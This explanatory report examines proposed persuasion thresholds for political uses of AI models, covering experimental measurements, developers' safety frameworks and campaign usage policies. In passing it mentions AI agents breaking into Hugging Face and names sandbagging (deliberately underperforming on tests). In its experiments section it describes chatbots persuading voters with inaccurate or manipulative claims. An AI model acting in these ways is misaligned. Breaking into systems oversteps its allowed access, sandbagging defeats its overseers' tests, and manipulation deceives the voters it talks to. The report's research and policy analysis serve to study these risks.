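# Persuasion Thresholds for AI Models Before Political Use

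## What would a persuasion threshold for political use decide?

A persuasion threshold is a proposed rule for companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer would measure how strongly a model changes people's political views, then either allow political uses only if the result was below a set level or require safeguards for them above it. Political use means any use of a model to influence votes, policy opinions or political participation. The idea comes from AI developers' safety policies. Twelve developers had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Most of these policies tie extra precautions to a model's ability to help with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks, and few cover persuasion.

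In the spring of 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group supporting Chris Taylor for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, sent text messages offering an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters it believed were undecided. Over 10,000 of them replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that the vendor, Convos, had trained the assistant on Taylor's voting history and policy positions. Taylor won easily, but we can't tell from the result how much the chatbot contributed, because the people who replied had chosen to do so and may have differed from other voters to begin with.

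Before agreeing to such a request, a developer would want to know how far a conversation with the model shifts a voter, compared with what the campaign would otherwise have sent. It would also want to know whether the shift comes from honest argument, how many people will actually talk to the model, and who the client is. A persuasion test measures the size of the shift and, if designed carefully, can help show whether it comes from honest argument.

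### Persuasion and its measurement

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws this line, building on a distinction from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Rational persuasion offers facts and evidence that the listener can examine and reject, as when a chatbot sets out a judge's rulings and answers objections to them. A chatbot that falsely tells an elderly voter that the other candidate will stop her pension is manipulating her, even if she does not believe it.

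For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model tries to manipulate people. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change when the model tries to change them. It includes the effects of both fair and unfair arguments, because a change in opinion is not enough to tell which kind caused it. A threshold based on efficacy alone would therefore not distinguish an honest chatbot from a dishonest one with the same score.

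Researchers measure efficacy with a randomised experiment. For example, they might randomly split 2,000 adults into two equal groups. One group talks to a chatbot that argues for a proposed law, and the other talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as cooking. Afterwards everyone says whether they support the law. If 50% of the cooking group and 54% of the other group support it, the persuasive effect is the difference, 4 percentage points. Relative to the cooking group's 50%, that is a rise of 8%. Because only chance decided who talked about what, the two groups were alike on average beforehand, so the researchers can attribute the difference to the conversation. The effect is a net figure, so the chatbot may have won over six people in every hundred and put off two.

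Chance also leaves a margin of error. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true effect, runs from just below zero to just over 8 points. With 10,000 in each group, it runs from about 2.6 to 5.4. A developer with a limit of 5 points would learn almost nothing from the smaller experiment, and even the larger one would not quite establish whether the effect exceeds the limit.

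Percentage points can measure a change in average ratings rather than in the share of people who hold a view. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), participants rated their agreement with a statement on a percentage-point scale, and the effect was the difference between the two groups' average ratings. A four-point effect on such a scale can mean that many people agreed slightly more with an idea while nobody switched from opposing it to supporting it. The choice of unit also changes how large a result looks. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition charged to state residents. The chatbot moved an index of three questions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and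 the share of people who supported the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points. Both results come from the same conversations, so anyone setting a threshold has to specify its unit.

A threshold also has to name its baseline, the alternative against which the experimenter compares the model, such as no message, a neutral chat, a campaign advertisement or a human canvasser. Uplift is how much more someone can achieve with the model than with that alternative. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had survey participants discuss UK policy questions by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. In their first experiment, the AI models moved opinion about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. The models beat ordinary people recruited online by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. If the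 limit were 10 points of uplift, a developer would block these models using the neutral chat as the baseline but clear them using the debaters. Researchers and developers disagree about which baseline is right.

A capability threshold is a stated level of measured ability at which a developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or prohibiting a use. A gate is a rule that permits a use only when the model has passed a stated test. A developer can measure persuasion without having a gate, for example by publishing the result and letting campaigns use the model regardless of the score.

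### A ladder of political uses

Campaigns already use language models for very different jobs, which can be roughly ranked by how little a person still does between the model's output and the voter.

The lowest level of political use is internal research, where voters see nothing the model writes. Republican strategists use a platform called Aaru to build pools of simulated voters, poll them, and guess how real voters would respond to an advertisement, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). At the next level, the model drafts a speech and a person edits and delivers it. Consultants told Deseret News that many campaigns now work this way. The third level is mass messaging, where everyone gets the same text, leaflet or video. In January 2026 Ken Paxton, a candidate in the Texas Senate primary, paid for a 40-second AI-generated clip of the incumbent, John Cornyn, dancing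 with a Democrat. A person still approves such an advertisement before it goes out.

That check weakens when the model writes a different message for each recipient, because no campaign has the staff to read a million variants. It weakens further with a chatbot that argues with voters, since each reply depends on what the voter has just written. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (July 2026), a Republican strategist said that in almost all cases a human writes the opening text and the AI takes over once somebody answers. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that by late October a growing number of midterm campaigns had such chatbots, which can hold thousands of conversations a day and in some cases try to change minds. The most autonomous systems would be agents that plan and run the outreach themselves, choosing whom to contact,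 trying out arguments, and putting more effort into whatever worked. A Republican operative told Axios in April 2026 that AI agents that do part of this, phoning voters to win them over, were on the horizon.

The ladder ranks uses by human involvement, but persuasive power does not rise evenly from one rung to the next. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, while turning a fixed message into a conversation added 2.9 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. Harm does not follow the ladder closely either, since a model-drafted speech that a president reads on television may persuade more people than any chatbot.

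### Release, uses and safeguards

Suppose the campaign's developer learns that its model moves opinion by 12 points compared with a neutral chat. This result leads to three decisions that are easy to confuse.

One decision is whether to release the model at all. A score of twelve points would seldom justify keeping it from everybody, because most people want it for code, schoolwork or business letters, and much of its persuasiveness comes from its skill at explaining a case clearly. The answer may change if the developer plans an open-weight release, in which anyone can download the model's trained parameters, modify them and run the model on their own machines. The developer then has no practical way to refuse campaigns the use of it. The model's score may also change after release. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a second model that picked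 the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. Its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model of the time.

If the developer keeps control of the model, it can decide separately which uses to allow. At the same 12 points, it could allow research and speech drafts, where campaign staff read the output first, and refuse chatbots that argue with voters. It could also allow a chatbot for an election office that wants more people to register, though that too is political deployment.

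Each permitted use then needs its own safeguards. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, NPR reported. This is fair to voters, but there is little reason to think it makes the chatbot less persuasive. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot present itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others, the immediate effects were the same. Hackenburg and colleagues did reduce an AI's effect, by 4.2 points, when they limited it to messages of about 50 words written at roughly the pace of a human debater. That left it level with debaters who had received extra coaching. A developer worried about the 12 points could impose a similar limit, but one worried about false claims would need a different safeguard, such as checking the chatbot's statements against a list of approved sources.

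### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A figure of twelve points describes a model under test conditions and doesn't measure how much harm would follow in an election. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. Aviation has had risk thresholds for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A political risk threshold might state that a given use must not raise the chance that deception decides a national election by more than one in ten thousand.

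Koessler and colleagues call capability only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who uses the model, how many people use it, and how well society has prepared. With persuasion, capability and risk usually differ most because of reach. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and Chen and colleagues criticise earlier research for measuring only acceptance. When they advertised a conversation with a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered a dollar for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote the chatbot at least two messages. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same point about propaganda, which AI can produce in any quantity without supplying an audience that trusts it.

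The arithmetic for the opening case is short:

net votes gained = people contacted × share who talk × effect per conversation

Models with the same persuasion score can gain very different numbers of votes, depending on how many people reply and when. If the effect is 4 points and, generously, carries over in full from survey answers to votes, 1.1 million texts would yield about 400 net votes at Wisconsin's reply rate of about 0.9%. Another vendor told NPR that between 5% and 10% of people respond to its texts, which would yield 2,200 to 4,400 votes. If all 1.1 million people talked to the chatbot, the figure would be 44,000. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. At that rate of decay, the 400 votes would become about 60 if the conversations took place half a year before polling day. Sixty votes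 can decide a town council seat but would make little difference in a race like Taylor's.

Gaining votes is not necessarily harmful, since campaigns exist to win people over. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) calls persuasion a legitimate and central part of democratic debate, and says the danger lies in particular conditions, such as foreign interference, the manipulation of vulnerable people and large-scale misinformation. A risk threshold can take account of those conditions, but a capability threshold can do so only if whoever sets it has thought about them beforehand.

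This seems to favour risk thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues agree in principle. But they point out that nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably, because there are few past incidents to learn from and a company that wants to proceed has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They recommend that a company first state how much risk it would accept, then trace how a capability could lead to harm and work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too great. The company would then base its day-to-day decisions mainly on that level.

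Crossing a limit can have consequences short of refusal. Koessler and colleagues describe industries that set two limits, with free use below the lower one, compulsory precautions between them, and a ban above the upper one. Exceeding a limit can also oblige a company to run further tests or to notify its board or a regulator. A developer could treat the campaign's chatbot similarly, with a lower limit that triggers safeguards and a higher one that rules the use out. Setting those limits is harder for political harm than for air crashes, where deaths are easy to count. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators and companies would first have to develop a suitable measure for harms such as disinformation and societal disruption.

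## What do AI companies do now about persuasion and political use?

Two kinds of company rules affect a campaign that wants to use a commercial model. Under a safety framework, the developer names dangerous capabilities, tests new models for them, and commits itself to safeguards if a model reaches a certain level. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product, however well or badly the model performs, and the company can suspend the accounts of customers who violate it. A persuasion threshold for political use would combine the two, because what customers may do would depend on a test result.

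### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, setting out how it tests models for catastrophic risks. Persuasion was one of the four risks it tracked, with cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For persuasion, it based the lower three grades on comparisons with what people can already write or do.

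| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are very common and have little impact |
| Medium | Content as persuasive as typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | A significant aid to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scams, like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
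| High | Content as effective as "a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A superhuman threat, useful for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The scale rests on the argument that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, such as a face-to-face conversation or a polished podcast, while a model can produce anything up to its own level with almost none. A model that writes no better than the average columnist can therefore pose a problem that the columnist doesn't.

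OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. A high score for persuasion would therefore have blocked release to all users, not just political campaigns. A medium score did not prevent release, even though OpenAI's description of that level mentions get-out-the-vote campaigns.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, as borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other category. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. OpenAI then gave medium ratings to o1 and its preview version. It found o1's written arguments about as persuasive as human ones on the same topics, but no better than those of top human writers. In early 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, *Deep Research System Card* (2025) and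 *GPT-4.5 System Card* gave three more models the same rating. None of these models reached high, so the rule did not block their release.

It is hard to tell what OpenAI would have counted as high. The models that beat elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are plainly more persuasive than a randomly chosen person. But the scale has no level between a randomly chosen person and a country-wide change agent, and nobody has measured how many points such an agent would shift opinion. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

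The ratings led to one safeguard aimed at politics. OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its protections because its reasoning models were becoming more capable and deep research had scored medium in all four categories. One new measure was training the models to refuse political persuasion tasks. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 to refuse them and investigated suspected influence operations (organised, often covert attempts to sway public opinion). These measures came close to a rule that ties a political restriction to a persuasion score. However, a lower score would not have let campaigns use the models, because OpenAI's usage policy prohibited that regardless of the score.

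### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

By then OpenAI doubted that it was measuring the right thing. It argued in the deep research report that real-world persuasion depends not only on how persuasively a model writes, but also on how well someone personalises the content, how widely they distribute it, and how often people see it. Deep research wrote impressive arguments, but it was slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI expected anyone planning mass persuasion to choose a cheaper model. Seven weeks later, on 15 April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework.

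The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework that Meta had published shortly before:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
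- **Severe:** the harm could reach the level that OpenAI defines as severe, with thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

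OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit the criteria but did not explain which ones it fails.

Severity is the most obvious obstacle. Suppose a foreign government used deceptive chatbots to tip a national election. Most people would call that a grave harm, but it need not kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Under OpenAI's definition, it would count only if it led to harm on that scale, for example if the new government started a war. This also makes the causal path less plausible. It is easy to describe how a chatbot could win votes, but those votes would lead to thousands of deaths only through the decisions of many other people.

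Researchers can measure changes in opinion, but OpenAI asks for a test that tracks severe harm. That harm also depends on how many voters a campaign reaches and whether it lies to them.

Persuasion has a stronger case for meeting the novelty criterion. Propaganda and canvassing are old, but in 2021 no campaign could hold thousands of individually argued conversations a day at little cost, and OpenAI's criterion takes scale and cost into account. Persuasion may or may not meet the last criterion. Changes of opinion often fade, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they followed up with participants months later, and opponents have time to reply. But an election result usually stands for years, even if voters later learn they were deceived.

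All this concerns persuasion at roughly its present strength. A model at the old critical level, able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, could presumably talk laboratory staff into handing over a pathogen. That harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, cites the old critical level in objecting to the removal. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook", and objects more generally to a framework that covers only specific, measurable threats that meet all five criteria at once.

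Mowshowitz also complains that persuasion is missing from the 2025 framework's second list, called Research Categories, and this complaint is harder to answer. The list is for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it includes nuclear weapons and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI promises to study these capabilities and develop better tests for them. Persuasion can't have been left out for failing the criteria, since the list is for capabilities that fail them.

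OpenAI's other reason was that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its own contribution, it cited its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Such records can help voters recognise a fake video, but they do much less about persuasion by a chatbot that is open about being one. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, disclosing that the chatbot was an AI did not weaken its immediate persuasive effect.

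Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at the policy institute RAND Europe, saw the change as a shift in approach. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through measures it already had. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) supports the second possibility. It assigns persuasion to three existing measures: the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave; the company's restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying; and its investigations of misuse. None of these requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is.

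### OpenAI since the removal

OpenAI has kept to the shorter list. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first report under the new version, gives results for the three tracked categories, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the same three. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework again. Its own AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the critical level in cybersecurity. The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security, and do not mention persuasion. Persuasion is also missing from the seven points that OpenAI listed as most important in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

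However, manipulation has reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The definition covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act.

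OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), but it gives manipulation one short paragraph and no tiers. It estimates how likely and how severe the other harms are, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still at an early stage. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than testing before release.

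This makes sense for influence operations, which may depend on fake accounts and coordinated posting. No test of a model on its own would reveal these, but OpenAI can look for suspicious patterns in how its customers use the product. However, customers' activity doesn't show how far voters' opinions have moved, and an operation's messages may already have gone out by the time investigators notice it. Monitoring helps even less when a political campaign openly asks to run a chatbot, because the developer has to decide whether to allow it before there is any activity to monitor.

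### Google's harmful manipulation level

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google announced a new "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Google uses this term for the capability threshold at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), dated 17 April 2026, keeps the level and labels it exploratory.

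A model reaches the level if its manipulative capabilities are strong enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in "identified high stakes contexts" through interactions with it. Additional harm "at severe scale" must also be reasonably expected as a result. Each of these conditions narrows the level, but Google still has to judge what meets it.

"Systematically" suggests an effect that recurs across many people and conversations, so a few dramatic cases would not be enough. "Substantially" implies a minimum size, but Google gives no number or unit, so it is unclear whether an effect of 4 points on a survey scale would qualify. "Beliefs and behavior" appears to require both. A chatbot that changed what people told a pollster but not how they voted would presumably not qualify, and the political experiments described so far measured opinions.

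The phrase "identified high stakes contexts" means somebody has to choose the contexts. The definition doesn't mention elections, though they are an obvious candidate, and Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind included public policy among the subjects of their manipulation study. The definition also refers to interactions, which fits a chatbot that argues with voters much better than a speech or leaflet that the model drafts and a campaign sends out.

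Google does not attach a figure to "severe scale" either. It counts harm as additional if the harm goes beyond what would happen without generative AI. Because Google refers to expected harm, a small chance of a very large harm could be enough. Under this open wording, Google could count political damage that OpenAI's measure of deaths and dollars excludes, but it could also decide that a swayed election is not severe.

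Google's levels for weapons and cyberattacks contain no numbers either. The company also warns that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that it may change its manipulation level substantially. Without a number, an outsider who knew a model's exact persuasive effect still couldn't tell whether the model had reached that level.

Google sets an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the manipulation level. If a model crosses this threshold, Google examines it more closely, with outside experts where needed, and draws up a response. If Google concludes that the model has reached the manipulation level, it recommends protecting the model's parameters against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends no stronger protection, because it expects manipulation to do its harm relatively slowly and believes society can defend itself.

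Google then has to make the model safe enough to release. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, suspend accounts or verify users' identities. Staff test whether these safeguards work and write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body has to approve the safety case before Google releases the model to the public.

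None of this is a rule about political use. If a model stays below the level, the framework treats the manipulation risk as acceptable and puts no limit on what campaigns do with the model. In April 2026 Google added lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe, though none for manipulation. If a model goes above the level, Google might refuse campaign chatbots as one of its safeguards, or it might reduce the risk another way and keep serving campaigns.

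The reviewers may also consider what competitors sell. Google reasons that its own release adds little risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. That is true of each release taken separately, but if every developer reasoned this way, all of them could release highly persuasive models and cite the others' models as justification.

### Other developers' frameworks

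xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, also has a category for harmful manipulation in its framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, draws two lines. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. In July 2025 the laboratory applied this scheme to a range of recent models and placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none in the red. Many of the models belonged to other organisations, which have no obligation to act on the result.

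Several large developers have left persuasion out of their safety frameworks. Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft's, from the same month, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and highly autonomous AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has focused on weapons and on AI that could speed up AI research. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but decided that it did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments.

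Six months earlier, Anthropic had published an experiment measuring how persuasive its own models were. Google faced the same scientific uncertainty as Anthropic and still wrote a provisional level. It is reasonable not to commit to a precise number when the science is uncertain, but even a vague level obliges a company to keep testing.

### Rules for campaigns

Usage policies deal with politics much more directly. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a guide to its 2026 rules, prohibits using the company's products to produce or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It gives examples of both permitted and prohibited uses.

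| OpenAI allows | OpenAI prohibits |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech or script that a person will deliver | Creating campaign emails, texts, robocalls, posts or personalised advertisements |
| Brainstorming slogans and themes that a person will deliver | Writing different versions of a message for different voters |
| Analysing data for budgets, policy and trends | Working out which voter should receive which message |
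| Summarising polls and research for staff | Running a public chatbot that talks with voters, donors or journalists |

OpenAI's rules allow a model to help write a political speech but not to produce mass political messages. They prohibit individualised messages even when a person reads each one before it goes out. The rules apply to everyone, so a volunteer who uses a model to write hundreds of posts for a candidate breaks them, as the candidate's own staff would. The chatbot that texted Wisconsin voters about Chris Taylor would also have broken them if it had run on an OpenAI model.

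OpenAI restricts political use based on scale and automation, regardless of how persuasive a message is. It allows a speech that millions will watch on television but prohibits a batch of unpersuasive fundraising emails. The 2023 argument about cost helps explain this rule. A candidate can give only so many speeches, however well drafted, but a model can write personal messages to a million voters for almost nothing. Although OpenAI no longer grades persuasion, its campaign rules still address the danger it described when it did.

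OpenAI says it limits some campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". This implies that the limits are temporary, but OpenAI doesn't explain how to tell when society has adapted, and it gives no date or other condition for lifting them.

Other developers restrict less, or restrict different things. Anthropic banned all campaign and lobbying content until September 2025, when it began allowing ordinary political writing and research while continuing to prohibit deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans misleading claims about government or elections that are intended to deceive, but has no general ban on campaigning. Meta's terms for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, don't ban campaigning either, but they prohibit disinformation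 and passing off the model's output as human work.

The companies disagree mainly about whether honest persuasion becomes a problem when it is cheap to produce, automated or targeted. OpenAI would not let a campaign generate an honest leaflet to send unchanged to every household in a district. The other three companies' rules, as described here, seem to allow it. If the campaign then used the model to decide which voters should get which version, Anthropic would object as well. If it added a false polling date to keep the other side's supporters at home, it would breach all four policies.

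### Persuasion scores and political restrictions

If a developer's next model moved opinion by 8 points, up from 4 for the previous one, OpenAI's campaign rules would apply in the same way. Campaigns could still use the new model for speeches, although its drafts might be much more effective, and still could not use it for mass texts. The same rules would apply if the effect had fallen to zero. At Google, the result might trigger an alert and lead to new safeguards, but these would come from an assessment of the whole model, and a campaign would notice them only if one happened to affect its work.

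In cybersecurity, a measurement can change what a company does. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the critical level, it began to monitor every internal use of the model that involved software tools, and it kept many of its training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security standards. By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and said the model needed stronger safeguards. A comparable rule for persuasion would base a decision about campaigns on a test result. Of the political restrictions described above, only the refusal training of early 2025 came close to this, and OpenAI stopped rating persuasion within weeks.

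There are good reasons to keep political restrictions separate from scores. A campaign manager can read OpenAI's list and know whether a planned use is acceptable without waiting for an experiment or arguing over its margin of error. Companies can also ban fake endorsements and deceptive videos because they are wrong, whether or not they work. And a company may not want to let one party use a model and then, after an upgrade, refuse the other party.

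But a fixed ban may deny useful help to a town council candidate who can't afford a copywriter, even if the model's texts are no more persuasive than a volunteer's. Uses that were harmless with a weak model also stay permitted as models improve, and a company that has stopped measuring persuasion may not notice that those uses have become more powerful.

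## How far do current models move political opinions?

Universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, have run the largest published experiments on AI persuasion. In their surveys, a conversation of about ten minutes usually moved opinion on a policy by 8 to 20 points. Effects on stated votes were smaller, at two or three points in the 2024 US presidential election. Participants gave most of these answers right after the conversation, and none of the experiments counted real votes.

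### What human campaigns achieve

Political scientists have struggled to detect any effect of ordinary campaigning on whom Americans vote for. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted a random selection of voters and left the rest alone. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

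Some campaigning does work, at least for a while. Mother Jones noted in an account of the research that advertising a few months before an election can look promising, but the effect wears off by polling day. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes a more lasting success. Campaigns rarely know which groups of voters they can persuade, but Working America, a canvassing organisation, used early experiments to find out, then concentrated on those groups. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing whom to visit from polls, experience and intuition.

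Political advertisements are little more persuasive than canvassers. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments and found small effects regardless of context, message, sender or audience.

A chatbot's 13-point effect on opinion can't be compared directly with a canvasser's zero effect on votes, because the two figures come from very different settings. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to read or watch the message, often ask about a policy rather than a candidate, and collect the answer within minutes. Human messages do well under those conditions too. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points. Kalla had also put the effect of campaign contact at zero. Only a comparison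 within one setting can show whether AI persuades better than people do.

### Model size, training and prompts

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared the most models. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about politics. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted an average of seven turns (one message from each side per turn) and nine minutes. People in the control group had no persuasive conversation.

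Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points. The later training that turns a raw model into a finished product mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, moved opinion by 8.6 points (August 2024) and 11.8 points (March 2025). The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. A developer therefore can't predict a model's persuasiveness from its size, or assume that it stays the same when the model is updated under the same name.

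Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. One method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. It added only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The other method, reward modelling, did better. It worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o, and recorded how far each participant's opinion moved.
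2. They trained a second model to read an unfinished conversation and predict that movement.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies at every turn. The second model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Using a scoring model to choose among replies increased the persuasive effect of open-weight Llama models by 2.3 points on average, but added only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained for commercial use. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these commercial models write more uniform replies, which would leave the scoring model less to choose from.

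Reward modelling of this kind does not alter the persuading model, so a customer could use it on a commercial model without access to the parameters, by requesting several replies and sending the one the reward model scores highest. A developer that tests only its own model, one reply at a time, would miss any persuasiveness a campaign vendor adds this way.

The prompt, meaning the instructions a customer gives the model, mattered about as much. A basic prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while one that told it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6. Techniques that campaigners rate highly, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (using sympathetic questions and personal stories), did worse than the basic prompt. No method of personalisation added more than one point.

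The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this pattern. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

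### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated fact-checker, validated against professionals, which rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Under the most persuasive combination, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

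When researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When a persuasive model makes false claims, it is more likely because it has been pushed to produce many claims and has run out of sound ones.

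If so, a developer could improve accuracy without losing much persuasiveness. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised the accuracy of the Llama models by about 5 points without changing their persuasiveness.

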